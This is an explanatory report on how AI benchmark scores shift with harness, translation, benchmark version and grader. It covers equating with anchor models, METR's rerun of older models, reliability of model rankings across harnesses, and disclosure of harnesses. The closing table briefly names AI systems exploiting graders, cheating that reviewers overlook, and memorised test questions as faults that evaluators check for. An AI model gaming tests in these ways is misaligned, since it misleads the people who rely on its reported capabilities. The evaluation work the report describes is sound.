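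An average can also hide differences that cancel out. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose totals on a set of reasoning tasks differ by 7 correct answers out of 5,761. One does better on an adjective-ordering task and the other on a logical deduction task. Each task has 250 questions, so dropping either one could easily change the ranking.

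Translating a test affects some questions much more than others. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares models' answers to translated questions with their answers to the English originals. Even after a correction for the overall shift in difficulty, 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 31.8% of those in MMLU functioned differently in translation. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. The analysis does not identify the cause for each question, which may be a poor translation or a topic that models learned mostly from English text.

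Judging models can have the same problem. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), nine language models rated comments for hate speech on ten questions. In 30 of the 90 model-question pairs, the model was significantly stricter or more lenient on the question than its general severity would predict. Correcting only for each judge's overall severity would leave those errors in place.

Task-by-task comparisons need care because each task requires its own statistical test. With 500 tasks and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 25 tasks will look different by chance even if none really changed. With only a few models under each condition, the comparison will also miss many real differences.

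### Equating with anchor models

Equating converts scores from one version of a test to the scale of another. It relies on anchors, which are test-takers or questions common to both versions. Older models make convenient anchors because their parameters stay the same between runs, so they don't get practice from the first version as a pupil would.

Suppose an old model scores 60% under the old conditions and 75% under the new ones. A new model scores 90%, but only under the new conditions, so the published record shows a rise of 30 points. The anchor gives the shift in log-odds:

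log(0.75/0.25) − log(0.60/0.40) = 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69

The new conditions doubled the old model's odds of success from 1.5 to 3, which raised its log-odds by 0.69. Subtracting 0.69 from the new model's log-odds of 2.20 gives about 1.50, which corresponds to a score of 82%. This is the same as halving the new model's odds from 9 to 4.5. Of the apparent 30-point gain, 22 points remain, and the change in conditions accounts for the other 8.

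The result depends on the scale. An evaluator who subtracted the anchor's 15-point gain would put the new model at 75% under the old conditions, which leaves a rise of only 15 points. The log-odds scale usually makes more sense near the ceiling, where a model has few failures left to fix, but choosing it is still an assumption. With 500 tasks per run and independent errors, the 95% interval for the 82% estimate runs from about 75% to 87%.

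An evaluator who has run both models under the new conditions can compare 75% with 90% directly. Equating is necessary when the old model is no longer available, or when someone wants to compare the new model with a threshold set under the old conditions.

The method fails if the new harness helps some models more than others. In the invented two-by-two grid, the new harness raised the old model's score from 40% to 55% and the new model's from 50% to 80%. An evaluator using the old model as the anchor would estimate the new model's score in the old harness at 69%, when it was 50%.

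An experiment by Zhang and colleagues in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* allows a check with real scores. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness could not compress its history or retry failed commands. The improved harness could do both, and the full harness also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

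| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

With GPT-5.4 as the anchor between the full and minimal harnesses, the conversion predicts a minimal-harness score of 51.8% for Kimi K2.6, which scored 52.0%. It predicts 57.2% for GLM-5.1, which scored 52.5%. An error that large on 100 tasks could come from chance or from a harness that suits GLM-5.1 unusually well.

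Several anchors are better than one, ideally from different developers and with a wide range of scores. Even then, converting the score of a new model stronger than every anchor requires extrapolation. The anchors also have to take the same benchmark as the new model, because *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the effect of a harness differed significantly between safety benchmarks.

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) extends the idea by adding an ability for each harness to the model's ability. This method can combine leaderboards that share some models or harnesses, and predict the results of untested pairings. But a simple sum cannot account for a model that works unusually well in one particular harness.

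### METR's rerun of older models

METR reran older models when it released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. The new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, and METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to a widely used framework called Inspect. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had been far from the frontier when they were released. These are some of the results:

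| Model | Old 50% time horizon | New 50% time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

No single conversion between the old and new versions fits all these models. An evaluator converting Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes on the new version to the old one would get 206 minutes with GPT-5 as the only anchor, or 494 minutes with the 0314 version of GPT-4. METR's actual measurement on the old version was 289 minutes.

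Most of the new estimates are within the old confidence intervals, so chance may explain some of the individual changes. Together, though, the changes made progress look faster, because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which would mean the two versions measure slightly different quantities. These figures predate METR's March correction to its fitting procedure.

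The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that trend combines results from both versions of the test. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it joined their old horizons to the new ones for later models. If rerunning the early models had lowered their horizons, as it did GPT-4's, the trend would have shown faster growth over the whole period.

METR separated the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software by running some models in all four combinations. For o3, the time horizons were:

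| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks lengthened o3's time horizon in both Vivaria and Inspect. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect shortened it on the old tasks and hardly changed it on the new ones. METR also compared the two frameworks on each task in the old suite, using five models. Only three tasks differed significantly, which could easily be chance with so many tasks. However, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, so the move did not affect all models equally.

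Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested whether a constant shift could link the two versions. He fitted a line to seven models' horizons on a logarithmic scale:

log(new horizon) = α + β × log(old horizon)

If the slope β is 1, every horizon changes by the same factor. Costa estimates β at 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, a model whose horizon was 10 times another's on the old version would have one about 16 times as long on the new version. The interval only just excludes 1, and seven models are too few for a precise estimate. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 models with similar scatter.

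He also compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, using six models tested on both. The slope was 0.98 on the log-odds scale but 1.31 for plain percentages, so a constant shift fitted only the log-odds. This supports using log-odds for this pair of tests, although the interval for the log-odds slope is wide (0.79 to 1.16). A good fit doesn't show that the two tests measure the same skill, because MMLU-Pro has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning.

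### Indexes that combine benchmarks

Some researchers link dozens of benchmarks, using models tested on more than one of them as anchors. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a new model can be rated without being tested on the older, saturated benchmarks. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

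*Frontier Lag* also reports that the index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as effort level and provider. This avoids penalising a model for a faulty provider, but a model tested many times has more chances to get a high score by luck. The index also counts a gain from better test settings as an increase in the model's ability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that Epoch AI's method uses average scores because results on individual questions are often unavailable. The method therefore can't detect differential item functioning. Splitting one benchmark into two would also double its weight without adding any data.

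*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions and limits the influence of scores far from what a model's other results predict. These outliers are also worth publishing, because a model that scores far higher than expected on one benchmark may have been trained on the questions or run with a specially tuned harness.

The benchmarks that link older and newer models can be unreliable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, tested ten such benchmarks for differential functioning. One design compared models released before each benchmark, which could not have trained on it, with models released afterwards, but seven of the ten benchmarks had too few early models for this test. A second design grouped models by calendar year and flagged six of the nine benchmarks it could test. A flag could mean that newer models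 had memorised the linking questions, in which case an index would overstate their progress, or that developers had begun to train more on that kind of task.

### How reliably a benchmark ranks models

Researchers can divide the variance of results among the model, the harness, the tasks, the interactions among them (such as a model doing especially well on one task) and chance.

In October 2026, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this method to 29,923 runs from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They defined inter-harness reliability, which estimates how well two harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models on the same *n* tasks:

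ρ = (*M* + *MT*/*n*) / (*M* + *MT*/*n* + *MH* + *E*/*n*)

Here *M* is the variance between models, *MT* the interaction of model and task, *MH* the interaction of model and harness, and *E* the remaining variation, including chance. With many tasks, the formula approaches *M* / (*M* + *MH*). This ratio equals 1 if every model gains equally from a better harness, and 0.5 if the fit between model and harness varies as much as the models' ability does.

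The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. Their 95% intervals are wide (0.004 to 0.58 and 0.63 to 0.95, respectively) because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Changing the harness on Online-Mind2Web could therefore reorder the models almost completely or only moderately.

A benchmark can have high reliability and still be flawed or produce scores that depend on the harness. The data came from the original, faulty version of CORE-Bench Hard, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored far higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. A harness can raise scores a great deal without changing the ranking if it helps every model by a similar amount.

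The benchmarks were much better at ranking complete systems, with reliabilities from 0.94 to 0.99, than at ranking the models inside them, with reliabilities from 0.15 to 0.84. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy for a buyer choosing between the tested systems than for someone who wants to know which company has the better model.

Adding tasks would not solve the second problem. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Adding harnesses would help more. If *MH* equals *M*, then with unlimited tasks in each harness, reliability is 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four.

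Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks also helps rank models on agentic work in general. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.75 for nine benchmarks and 0.44 for one, with the same total number of tasks. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144, compared with over $47,000 for the full set, and still give a reliability of about 0.71. These projections from the fitted model depend on new tasks and harnesses resembling the existing ones.

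The share of variance due to the harness depends heavily on which models and harnesses are compared. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with three models and three harnesses, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. They had chosen models with nearly equal scores and built harnesses that differed in quality, which would produce a high ratio on almost any benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the model accounted for about nine times as much variance as the harness.

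They also report that pairs of models switched order in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Six is the most possible with three models and three harnesses, but random rankings would produce 4.5 reversals on average. With gaps between models as small as half a point, chance could account for many of the six reversals.

### Disclosing or locking the harness

In the same paper, which dates from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a Harness Card. The card would describe the harness in seven parts:

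- the environment and limits on steps
- the tools
- the handling of the model's context
- the rules for retrying and stopping
- the logs
- the checks on the model's work
- the permissions

Evaluators could compare models by running them all in one locked harness, meaning one whose settings stay fixed. They could also use a factorial comparison, running at least two models in each of at least two harnesses and reporting how often the ranking changes between harnesses.

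The right choice depends on whether the claim is about a model or a complete system. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that leaderboards should separate the two kinds of result. They add that showing that either result holds in other conditions requires tests in those conditions.

The main objection to a locked harness is that it favours some models, and this applies even to general-purpose designs. METR (2026) found in preliminary tests that Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, although it had not optimised either for a particular model family. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave the lock optional. A locked harness also hides improvements in harness design, which matter to users.

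Even full disclosure does not stop a developer from picking the harness that most favours its own model, a problem that Zhang and colleagues leave open. Testing each model in several harnesses makes such a choice visible, but three models in three harnesses need nine sets of runs instead of three. ARC Prize now publishes one score from a shared harness and another from the developer's own, a compromise that needs fewer runs.

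### A check for each kind of change

An evaluator may need several checks at once, because one fault can hide another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that the official grader for tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, does check outcomes. It also found that the choice among the benchmark's four harnesses moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale of 0 to 1 and changed the ranking of models, which an audit of the grader alone would have missed.

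| What changed | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Run the same models in both harnesses, more than once | Different effects on models outside the test |
| Tools or internet access | Run the same tasks with the access removed | Answers the model remembers from training |
| Token, time or memory budget | Run the same system at several budgets | Gains beyond the largest budget tested |
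| Provider or API | Compare scores with the developer's own API on the same questions | Faults that both services share |
| Grader or judging model | Re-grade saved answers and have people mark a sample | How systems would have answered under the new rule |
| Repaired or removed tasks | Rerun older models and compare scores on the unchanged tasks | Faults in tasks that nobody flagged |
| Exploits | Review transcripts and grade the work in a clean environment | Exploits inside the submitted work, and cheating that reviewers overlook |
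| Contamination | Retest on new questions, with reference models to judge their difficulty | Gains from practice with the same type of task |
| Selective submission | Retest the published model and ask how many variants the developer tried | Real gains that apply only to that benchmark |
| Benchmark version | Run several anchor models on both versions | Unequal shifts, if the anchors are few or much weaker than the new model |
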